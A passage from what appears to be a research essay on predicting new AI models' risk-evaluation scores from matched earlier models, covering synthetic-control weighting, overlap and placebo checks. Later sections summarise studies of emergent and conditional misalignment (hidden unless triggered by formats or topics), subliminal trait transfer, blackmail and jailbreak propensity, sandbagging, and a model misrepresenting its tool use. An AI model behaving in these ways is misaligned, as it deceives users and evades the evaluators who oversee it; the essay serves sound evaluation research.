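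Austin also recommends comparing the variances of the two groups, which can reveal this kind of problem. That doesn't work with one new model, because a single value has no variance. The evaluator can instead average each set member's distance from the new model, using the set's weights. With weights of 2/3 on D and 1/3 on E, the average distance from N is 0.40 standard deviations. Without D, the synthetic-control formula would give weights of 0.78 to E and 0.22 to B. That mixture would still be within 0.1 of N on both compute and reinforcement-learning share, but the average distance would be 0.85 because B is very different from N.

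Yes-or-no facts are safer in this respect. If the new model's developer didn't filter the data, the set's average can match only if every member with nonzero weight also had unfiltered data. When the averages match on several such facts, combinations of those facts match too.

### How many models the set is worth

Weighting usually improves balance by relying more on some models than others. The effective number of comparison models measures the cost of this. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

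> effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

With equal weights, D and E count as 2 models. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, they count as 1 ÷ (4/9 + 1/9), or 1.8. The family set counts as 3, so it ranks among the best by this measure alone, even though it is the worst set in the example. Cohn and Zubizarreta describe the general problem as a trade-off between balance and sample size. In the example, adding B to D and E raises the effective number from 2 to 3 but worsens the balance too much to be worthwhile.

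The effective number is only a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) finds that a closely related formula from computer simulation depends on several assumptions and approximations. For AI models, the most doubtful assumption is that each model is separate evidence. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, weighted equally, would have an effective number of 2 even though they share the same parameters. If D and E learned from the same teacher model, 1.8 is too high.

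An effective number of 1.8 is too small to give a useful margin of error. The ordinary formula for a 95% prediction interval, applied to two scores of 55 and 61, gives 58 plus or minus 66, which covers the whole scale from 0 to 100. The evaluator can still report that both close matches scored above 50 and that the best guess for N is 57. It would be wrong to report that N's score of 59 is 2 points worse than expected, because the expected score isn't known that precisely. The evaluator needs other evidence to say how large a gap would be surprising, such as how far off the same rule's predictions have been for earlier models.

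### Carrying an uncertain input through

So far the example has treated every entry in the record as exact. Suppose D's developer never published its compute, and outsiders can only place it between 26.1 and 26.9. That is a factor of about 2.5 either side of the original figure of 26.5, slightly narrower than the range Epoch AI gives for its most confident estimates.

The evaluator keeps the weights at 2/3 and 1/3, and keeps the standard deviation at 0.58 so that the results stay in the same units:

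| D's compute | Set's average compute | Standardised difference for N |
|---|---|---|
| 26.1 | 26.30 | 0.52 |
| 26.5 | 26.57 | 0.06 |
| 26.9 | 26.83 | −0.40 |

The reported balance of 0.06 is therefore much less certain than it looks. To be sure the balance is within 0.25, the evaluator would need to know that D's compute was between about 26.33 and 26.77, and few outside estimates are that precise.

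If D used only 10^26.1 FLOP, it scored 55 with much less compute than N, so N should probably score higher than the predicted 57. At roughly 13 points per standard deviation, the prediction would be about 7 points too low. If D used 10^26.9 FLOP, the prediction would be about 5 points too high. The corrected predictions, about 64 and 52, are both above 50, so a decision that depends on whether N exceeds 50 doesn't require a better compute figure for D. If the limit were 60, the two predictions would fall on opposite sides of it, and it would be worth asking D's developer for the figure.

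### When no earlier model is close

Suppose N's developer had used ten times as much compute, giving a value of 27.6. The highest candidate, E, has a value of 26.7, which is 1.56 standard deviations lower. Overlap would fail in this case, because a weighted average can't be higher than its highest member, so no set of weights could close the gap.

Overlap can fail even when the new model is within the candidates' range on every variable. A model with the compute of E and the reinforcement-learning share of A would be within both ranges, but no candidate comes close to that combination. Statisticians therefore check whether the new case is inside the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the candidates. The more variables the evaluator uses, the more likely the new model is to be outside it. *Synthetic Control* (2026) treats being outside the hull as the usual case, even in economics.

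The most advanced AI models can lack close comparisons for a simpler reason. Developers often build them with more of some input, such as training compute, than anyone has used before. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 a year on the logarithmic scale, or 1.2 standard deviations in the example. An Epoch AI summary lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider assessing a model trained with much more compute would have no candidate with a similar public estimate.

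Overlap can also fail on variables other than compute. Epoch AI noted that the compute of leading models grew more slowly than people had expected as developers expanded post-training. A new model can therefore be well within the range of earlier models on total compute but far outside it on reinforcement learning.

Matching on measured behaviour can't supply an equal for a model that sets a record on a capability test. The frontier score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. Matching by label almost always yields a comparison model, such as an earlier Claude or GPT, however different the new one is, but the evaluator can't tell from the name that the comparison has become an extrapolation.

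The evaluator then has three options: extrapolate, make a weaker claim, or run the full evaluation.

#### Extrapolating a trend

The synthetic-control formula extrapolates without warning. It uses the prediction for the reachable point closest to the new case, which *Caliper Synthetic Matching* (2024) calls flat extrapolation. For N at 27.6, all the weight goes to E and the prediction is 61, as if eight times as much compute made no difference. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) notes that Abadie warned against using the method for a case far outside the candidates' range.

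Fitting a trend at least makes the assumption visible. The table compares the formula with two trends fitted to the five unfiltered models:

| Method | N at 26.6 | N at 27.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-control weights | 57 | 61 |
| Straight line | 56.5 | 79.5 |
| S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 100 | 57 | 85 |

The three methods nearly agree where there are similar models and differ by 24 points where there are none. The candidates' scores can't show which method is right, because none of the candidates has that much compute.

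Regression's problem with negative weights also gets worse at this distance. C's weight goes from −0.07 to −1.36, the largest in magnitude of any model's, though C used about 1/250 of N's compute. *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* explains that negative weights do no harm if the fitted relationship is correct, but can cause serious errors if it isn't.

Evidence from real models gives some reason to doubt trends in scale. Transformer reported that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but that testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. An evaluator who extrapolates should therefore name the trend, say how far it extends beyond the largest candidate, and give the results from at least one other plausible curve.

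#### Making a weaker claim

The evaluator may not need an exact prediction. If more compute never lowers this risk score when everything else stays the same, then N at 27.6 should score at least as high as a model like E, or about 61, so it probably exceeds a limit of 50. The evaluator can't conclude from this that N is below a limit of 70, which is the kind of evidence a developer needs to justify less testing. Even the conclusion that N exceeds 50 depends on E being a fair match in other respects, and E's larger share of reinforcement learning may have raised its score.

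The developer could also test a checkpoint of N from when it had used about as much compute as E. That comparison would have overlap, but it would apply to the checkpoint, not the finished model.

#### Running the full evaluation

A full evaluation takes the most resources, but it doesn't depend on any earlier model resembling the new one. I think it should be the default whenever overlap fails and the comparison is meant to show that a model is safe. The earlier models are still useful for deciding what to test first and for recognising a surprisingly low score that might indicate sandbagging.

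### Leaving out one model at a time

A prediction based on two models may depend almost entirely on one of them. To find out, the evaluator removes each candidate in turn and recalculates the weights. The Urban Institute guide *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy* (2017) attributes this leave-one-out test to Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller.

| Model left out | New weights | Compute difference | Reinforcement-learning difference | Prediction for N |
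|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | D 0.67, E 0.33 | 0.06 | 0 | 57 |
| A, B or C | No change | 0.06 | 0 | 57 |
| D | E 0.78, B 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.06 | 54 |
| E | D 1 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 55 |

The predictions range only from 54 to 57, so no single model determines the result. This is reassuring in case one model's record contains a mistake. If D's compute was really 26.1, for example, the formula would give D no weight and again predict 54. But N's actual score of 59 lies outside the range, so the range isn't a margin of error.

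Removing one model at a time can also miss a problem that several models share. If D and E both learned from the same teacher model, removing only one of them would leave the teacher's peculiarities in the prediction through the other. The evaluator should remove all the models of one lineage together. In this example, that would leave only N's relatives, A, B and C, and overlap would fail.

### Checking a result that should not differ

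The last check applies when the evaluator wants to know the effect of a change in training. The evaluator compares the models on a result that the change should not have affected, which statisticians call a placebo outcome. A large difference on that result suggests that the models differ in some other way, which may also have affected the risk score. Stuart describes two versions of this test. One uses an outcome measured before the treatment, and the other compares two comparison groups with each other.

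Such a check would be useful for F, because its data filter may not explain the whole 25-point gap between its score and N's. Removing documents about dangerous pathogens shouldn't affect a model's knowledge of history, so the evaluator could give both models a history test. If N scored 81 and F scored 79, the filter would remain a plausible explanation for the gap. If F scored only 60, it would probably be a weaker model in general, and the filter might explain little of the gap.

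For a change in post-training, the natural placebo is each base model's score on the same risk evaluation, because the new recipe can't have affected that score. If the base models already differ by 10 points, the evaluator shouldn't attribute a 10-point gap between the finished models to the recipe. Outsiders can run this check only when both developers release their base models.

The placebo must be sensitive to the same hidden differences as the risk score. A history test on which both models score 99% would not reveal those differences, and neither would a test of a skill that depends on entirely different training data. Even a well-chosen placebo can rule out only some explanations. N and F could score the same on history and still differ in how much they were trained on planning laboratory work.

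## Whether content, name or measured behaviour predicts best

In the invented example, matching on content came within 2 points of N's score, while matching on family name missed by almost 38. This is not evidence about real models, because the result follows from made-up numbers. The evidence from real models is more mixed. Most of it comes from ordinary benchmarks, because far more models have been tested on them than on risk evaluations. Much of it also comes from open models, because their developers publish more about training.

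### A generation gap that came from the data

Newer models usually outperform older ones, even with the same training compute. If this is because developers have become better at training models in general, it is useful to match comparison models by generation. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests another explanation, that the newer models were trained more on the kind of task in the tests.

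They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and ran each on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer material to pretraining. They then fitted this equation to the results of each test:

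> accuracy = score from guessing + slope × (log of compute above a threshold) + gap × (1 for newer models, 0 for older ones)

Newer models scored an average of 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU, and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, than older models with the same compute.

Next, they trained all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests (30 million tokens), and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems (200 million tokens). Each model was trained on the material three times, which took very little compute compared with pretraining. Afterwards the gap was 0.5 points on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

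To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of the larger old models with one pass through the practice material. The copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer generation had. When both the copies and the originals were then given the full practice, the difference disappeared again.

| Comparison at equal compute | MMLU (points) | GSM8K (points) |
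|---|---|---|
| Newer models minus older models | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice minus older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal practice for all | 0.6 | 0.6 |

They also changed the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Normally the tester checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and in that format newer and older models differed by at most about 1 point. When they listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. The questions required the same knowledge in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple choice.

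Differences between families shrank in the same way. Before the practice, Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with equal compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed almost the same trend. Llama 3 8B also came close to Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters but used similar pretraining compute.

This is good evidence for choosing comparison models by content, because a difference in training data explained what looked like a difference between generations or families. Like the filtering experiments and Liu and colleagues' study of 92 open models, it also shows that matching on compute alone isn't enough. Before the extra practice, an evaluator using older models with the same compute would have predicted newer models' GSM8K scores about 19 points too low. For a hacking evaluation, the equivalent of practice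 questions is training on security tasks, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro's.

An evaluator who can fine-tune the models could give each one the same training before testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks ranked the models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The training raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

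For risk evaluations, giving every model the same fine-tuning before testing mainly helps with open models, because an attacker could fine-tune them the same way. It doesn't measure what an ordinary user gets from a closed assistant, and it would be a poor way to compare propensities because the fine-tuning may change them.

### What a name adds when compute is known

Names may provide information that is missing from the record. If a company's models share data and unpublished methods that consistently raise scores, the company's name should improve a prediction even when the evaluator knows each model's compute.

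Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a regression to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU:

> log-odds of a correct answer = constant + slope × log compute + release period + developer + remainder

Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores, the developer for 14% and the release period for about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Some developers seemed to use compute far more efficiently than others. Microsoft's models scored as well as small developers' models would have with 60 times as much compute, compared with 2.3 times as much for DeepSeek's models.

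Knowing a model's developer therefore gives an evaluator information that compute doesn't. But the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and these are three of the companies whose models evaluators most want to predict. Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on outside estimates of compute for many of the large closed models, and they left out reasoning models. Their regression was fitted to existing scores, so it doesn't show how well a developer's name would predict the scores of its next release.

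Models from the same developer also varied widely in how efficiently they used compute. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. With the estimated slope, that is roughly the difference between scoring 65% and 35%. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the developer's name which of these two models a new one will resemble.

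A shared base model is a more specific reason for related models to behave alike. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treat the base model as a confounder because it affects all of a fine-tuned model's capabilities. They used a public leaderboard with scores on six benchmarks, and their main causal analysis covers more than 1,500 models. In one test, they hid some of the scores of models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-14B and then estimated them. Their estimates were more accurate when they used only the 332 models in the Qwen2.5-14B group than when they used all 4,576 models on the leaderboard.

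This supports matching models by lineage, which their names reflect only imperfectly. Jin and colleagues compared how the six scores varied together among models fine-tuned from each of eight popular base models. On a scale where 0 means the same pattern, the distance was only 0.02 between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, which come from different companies, but 0.31 between Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. Jin and colleagues also couldn't rely on the leaderboard to identify each model's base, because it often listed another fine-tuned model instead.

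The evidence that names predict behaviour is strongest for propensities. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether about 40 models from 12 developers would blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, and whether they would comply with harmful requests that came with a jailbreak. They then adjusted the results for general knowledge, measured by MMLU and GPQA. Among developers with at least three models, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in the models' ranks for blackmail and leaking, and 57% for jailbreaks. A likely reason is that propensities depend heavily on post-training, which each company does in its own way and rarely describes in full.

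A model can be a poor predictor of how safe another model in the same family is. Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm, a test of whether a model with tools will carry out harmful tasks, on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Llama 3.1 scored 0.78 for safety and Llama 3.3 scored 0.39, though their GPQA scores were within 4 points of each other. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so part of this gap may come from Llama 3.3 being better at finishing tasks.

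### Predicting from benchmark scores

A new model's benchmark scores depend on everything that went into it, including whatever the developer kept secret. This gives them a great advantage over content as a predictor, and the evaluator can usually measure them within days.

To combine many benchmarks into one number, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

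> expected score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method and now combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at each index value. An evaluator could fit the same kind of curve to a risk evaluation and use it to predict a new model's score.

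Ho and colleagues checked whether their capability estimates could predict METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models METR had tested and tried it on the rest. The estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Long tasks matter for hacking and misaligned action, so the result is encouraging for predicting what a model can do, although a time horizon isn't a risk score.

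The figure may overstate how well the method works, though. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and noted that comparing models released years apart raises such correlations, because those models differ on almost any task. An evaluator usually has to distinguish a new model from others released within a year or so, which is harder.

A single capability score also hides specialisation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general factor explains about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Models that score high on a second, much weaker factor tend to do well on tasks that need a computer or tools and badly on vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers on this factor were all Claude models. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall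 capability implied. If hacking ability depends on the same skills as coding, a general index would probably underestimate the cyber risk of Claude models. An evaluator could correct for this by using the developer's name, or by using coding benchmarks instead of the whole index.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe each model with a profile of abilities instead of a single number. They rated more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, and estimated 15 models' abilities on the same scales. If a question needs level 4 on a scale where a model has only reached level 2, the model will probably fail it, however strong it is elsewhere. Predictions based on these ratings were more accurate than those of the machine-learning methods used for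 comparison, especially on new kinds of task. In biological misuse, for example, a profile could distinguish a model that reasons well but lacks specialist knowledge from one that has the knowledge but reasons poorly.

Benchmark scores also predict better when combined with information about a model's content, such as its size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the general factor in benchmark scores was largely a proxy for model size. A method that used both size and scores, and allowed for measurement error, predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than one that extracts capabilities from scores alone.

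### When the trend breaks down

Predictions from compute or an index assume that the risk score follows a regular trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this assumption by looking at how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as pretraining loss fell. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls as training is scaled up. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, they jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

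The details of a test could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one study found that scores rose and fell as the loss decreased, while another found that scores rose steadily. The studies used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

Scores on individual benchmarks can rise irregularly even when an average over 40 benchmarks rises smoothly, and a risk evaluation is closer to a single benchmark than to an average. This makes it harder to predict risk scores from either content or benchmark indices. Some of the irregularity may come from differences in how much models were trained on the type of task being tested. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a simple trend in compute explained 63% of the variation in older models' MMLU scores, but 95% after the models were trained on 64,000 practice examples. An evaluator should therefore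 plot earlier models' risk scores against compute or the index before relying on either.

### Equal capability, unequal propensity

General benchmarks are much worse at predicting propensity than capability. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between general knowledge and success at customer-service tasks across 20 models released in 2024 and 2025. The correlation between general knowledge and safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. It weakened to −0.16 when newer models brought the total to 40. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 at first and 0.34 in the larger group. An evaluator couldn't rely on any of these figures to predict the next model's results.

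Sehwag and colleagues found that general capability is largely unrelated to propensity, based on a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety under pressure and its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The rating therefore accounts for about 1% of the variation in safety. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, chose harmful tools less often than most higher-rated models.

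Measured behaviour predicted much better when the quick test resembled the risk. After allowing for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, so their agreement is unsurprising. The overlap still helps prediction and supports the EU Code's use of benchmarks chosen for each risk. AgentHarm predicted blackmail and leaking poorly, with a correlation of 0.13.

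Even the 0.72 is uncertain. It comes from 19 models, and plausible values run from 0.17 to 0.97. Wang and colleagues saw early on that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, the correlation between doing well on AgentHarm and recognising harmless behaviour was −0.64, which suggested a strong trade-off. Across 18 models, it was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

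### A direct test of the three methods

None of these studies compares the three methods on the same risk scores. A direct test would take a series of recent releases and make three predictions for each, using only what an evaluator could have known on the day of release:

| Method | Prediction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The score of the last model with the same family name | One earlier result |
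| Content | The weighted average score of a content-matched set | A training record for every candidate |
| Measured behaviour | The score that earlier results imply for a model with the new one's index value | The new model's benchmark scores |

The evaluator would then run the full risk evaluation on every model, with the same instructions, tools and number of attempts, and compare the average error of each prediction method. A fourth prediction, the median score of all recent models, would show whether any method beats a crude guess.

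To keep the test fair, the index must leave out the risk evaluation, and the content record must leave out any figure copied from the rest of the family. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 should count as one release in a test of the underlying model. Sometimes no earlier model will be close enough for the content method to produce a prediction. Those releases are probably the hardest to predict, so the evaluator should compare errors only on releases where all three methods produced a prediction, and report how many releases were excluded.

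The results for capability and propensity should stay separate, because the evidence so far suggests that different methods will predict each best. Combining the methods would also show whether a name still improves the prediction once content and benchmark scores are known.

The test needs a fair number of releases. If two methods are equally good, each should predict more accurately about half the time. With 20 releases, one method would have to predict more accurately on at least 15 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, and on more if some of the releases are closely related.

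### The nearest thing to it so far

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of all three predictors, but OpenAI has run something close to a comparison of name and measured behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT in 20 different ways, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about its use of tools. One forecast assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2, which amounts to predicting by name. For the other, they took real conversations with earlier models, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included an improvement to the method made after the release.

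| Kind of misbehaviour | New model's simulated replies closer | Previous model's rate closer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 | 3 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 | 6 |
| All | 11 | 9 |

Overall, the previous model's rate was about as good a forecast as a large and expensive simulation. Where the rates changed substantially, the simulation did better in 8 of 11 cases, but if the two methods were equally good, it would still win at least 8 about one time in nine. The simulation also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted one. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they think better engineering could fix.

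The previous model is therefore a good guide when little has changed, but an evaluator doesn't know in advance which rates will change. Content might help identify them, since a new reward signal or tool would be a reason to distrust the previous model's rates for the behaviours it could affect, and to rely more on tests of the new model. Williams and colleagues did not include a forecast based on content, so their study can't show how well this would work.

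Outsiders could run a less accurate version of the simulation. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.8. About 64% of the time, the WildChat version correctly predicted which of two GPT-5-series models would misbehave less.

OpenAI already has the training records and benchmark scores it would need to add the missing forecasts. Its study covered four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and at that rate it would take about three years to cover 20. Several companies could reach 20 sooner by pooling their results. They would also need to pool results to test whether a rival's model is sometimes a better comparison than a company's own.

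## Differences that matching cannot remove

Comparison models can match the new model on every recorded variable and still differ from it in ways nobody recorded. Even small differences in training can have large effects. Since 2025, several experiments have found such effects from fine-tuning datasets that would look the same in many training records.

### A few thousand examples

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on Python tasks in which the assistant always wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without warning the user. Afterwards the model sometimes misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, such as by praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. A version fine-tuned on secure code didn't show this behavior, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment.

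The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions Betley and colleagues had picked for their interesting results, but only 6%, the fairer estimate, on 48 questions fixed in advance.

A record of "fine-tuned on Python tasks" would fit both versions. Even a full description of the code might not be enough, because in a third version the users said they wanted the flawed code for teaching, and that model passed the original tests.

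Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using 5,400 coding examples for each. They then asked the models to complete sentences, including one about being betrayed by someone they had trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship" when trained on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun when trained on insecure code.

When 12 models were each trained twice with different random seeds (a seed sets the random choices made during training), only two became misaligned both times, and three did so only once. Two models could therefore match down to the individual training examples and still behave differently. The learning rate, which sets how far each example changes the weights, also matters. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o, about three quarters of the misalignment disappeared, though the model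 still learned the coding task almost as well.

Removing harmful text from the fine-tuning data wouldn't reliably prevent such effects. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after fine-tuning on scatological ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even the top-voted ones caused some. Anthropic says one possible source of misalignment in its own models is training examples that each look harmless but together teach something harmful.

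### Clean on the standard test

Measuring behaviour doesn't always reveal the difference either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as a developer might do by accident or to dilute bad data. They then asked the usual questions both plainly and with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the training data.

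| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the plain questions, GPT-4o fine-tuned on 90% insecure code would look like a good match for GPT-4o fine-tuned on none. In the Python format, some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. Some also remained after further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour.

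In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

These results make a detailed record of post-training more valuable, because evaluators can use the subjects and formats in the data to choose which contexts to test. For example, an evaluator who knew about the recipes could ask the model about fishing.

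The problem can also be limited to one topic. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning one small model on well-behaved examples about privacy raised its rate of misaligned answers on that topic to 31.2%, but did not considerably change its results on broad alignment tests.

Models with the same overall misalignment rate can still differ in specific kinds of misbehaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured changes in eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Of the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions from 2025, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The largest differences were most often in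 deception. An evaluator who matches models on a broad misalignment score should therefore also check the specific behaviour that matters for the decision.

### Traits that pass between related models

Models also pass on traits that inspecting the training text would not reveal. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says cats.

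Cloud and colleagues found that subliminal learning largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Later work has found some transfer between model families, though usually much less. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences. A student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

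A capability can pass between models in the same way as a preference for cats, and it matters more for risk. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count letters in words. A student trained on the teacher's answers to general instructions improved at letter counting from about 27% to 60%, but a student with a different base model gained almost nothing.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. For small Pythia models, they counted how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and how large the increase was in those cases:

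| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A teacher model can pass a preference to a student with a different base, but a shared base makes the effect far stronger. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each next token. With this method, the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers increasingly use it, so the record should include whether a student learned from the teacher's text or from the teacher's probabilities.

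Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The effect also depended on the opening instructions. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under the instructions it had trained with, and in 0.9% under different ones. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when they trained all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. This evidence justifies recording each teacher's identity, but it can't predict which traits a commercial model has inherited.

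### How many models a lineage is worth

If related models share hidden traits, their results are not separate pieces of evidence. The effective number of comparison models from the section on balance assumed that they were. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula that allows for correlated errors:

> effective number = number of models ÷ [1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation]

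Kohli had nine leading models from seven families judge the relationship between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.39). The size of the effect varies with the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that 16 judges from five families were equivalent to 4.7 independent ones, and *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models were equivalent to 1.6.

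*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives correlations of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families for models that answer questions about images. At these correlations, five models from one family count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.67), or 1.4, independent models. Five from different families count as 1.6, only slightly more.

Other evidence suggests that choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only 2 to 7 percentage points on the two leaderboards they used. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation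 of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between models of the same family and others on estimation problems.

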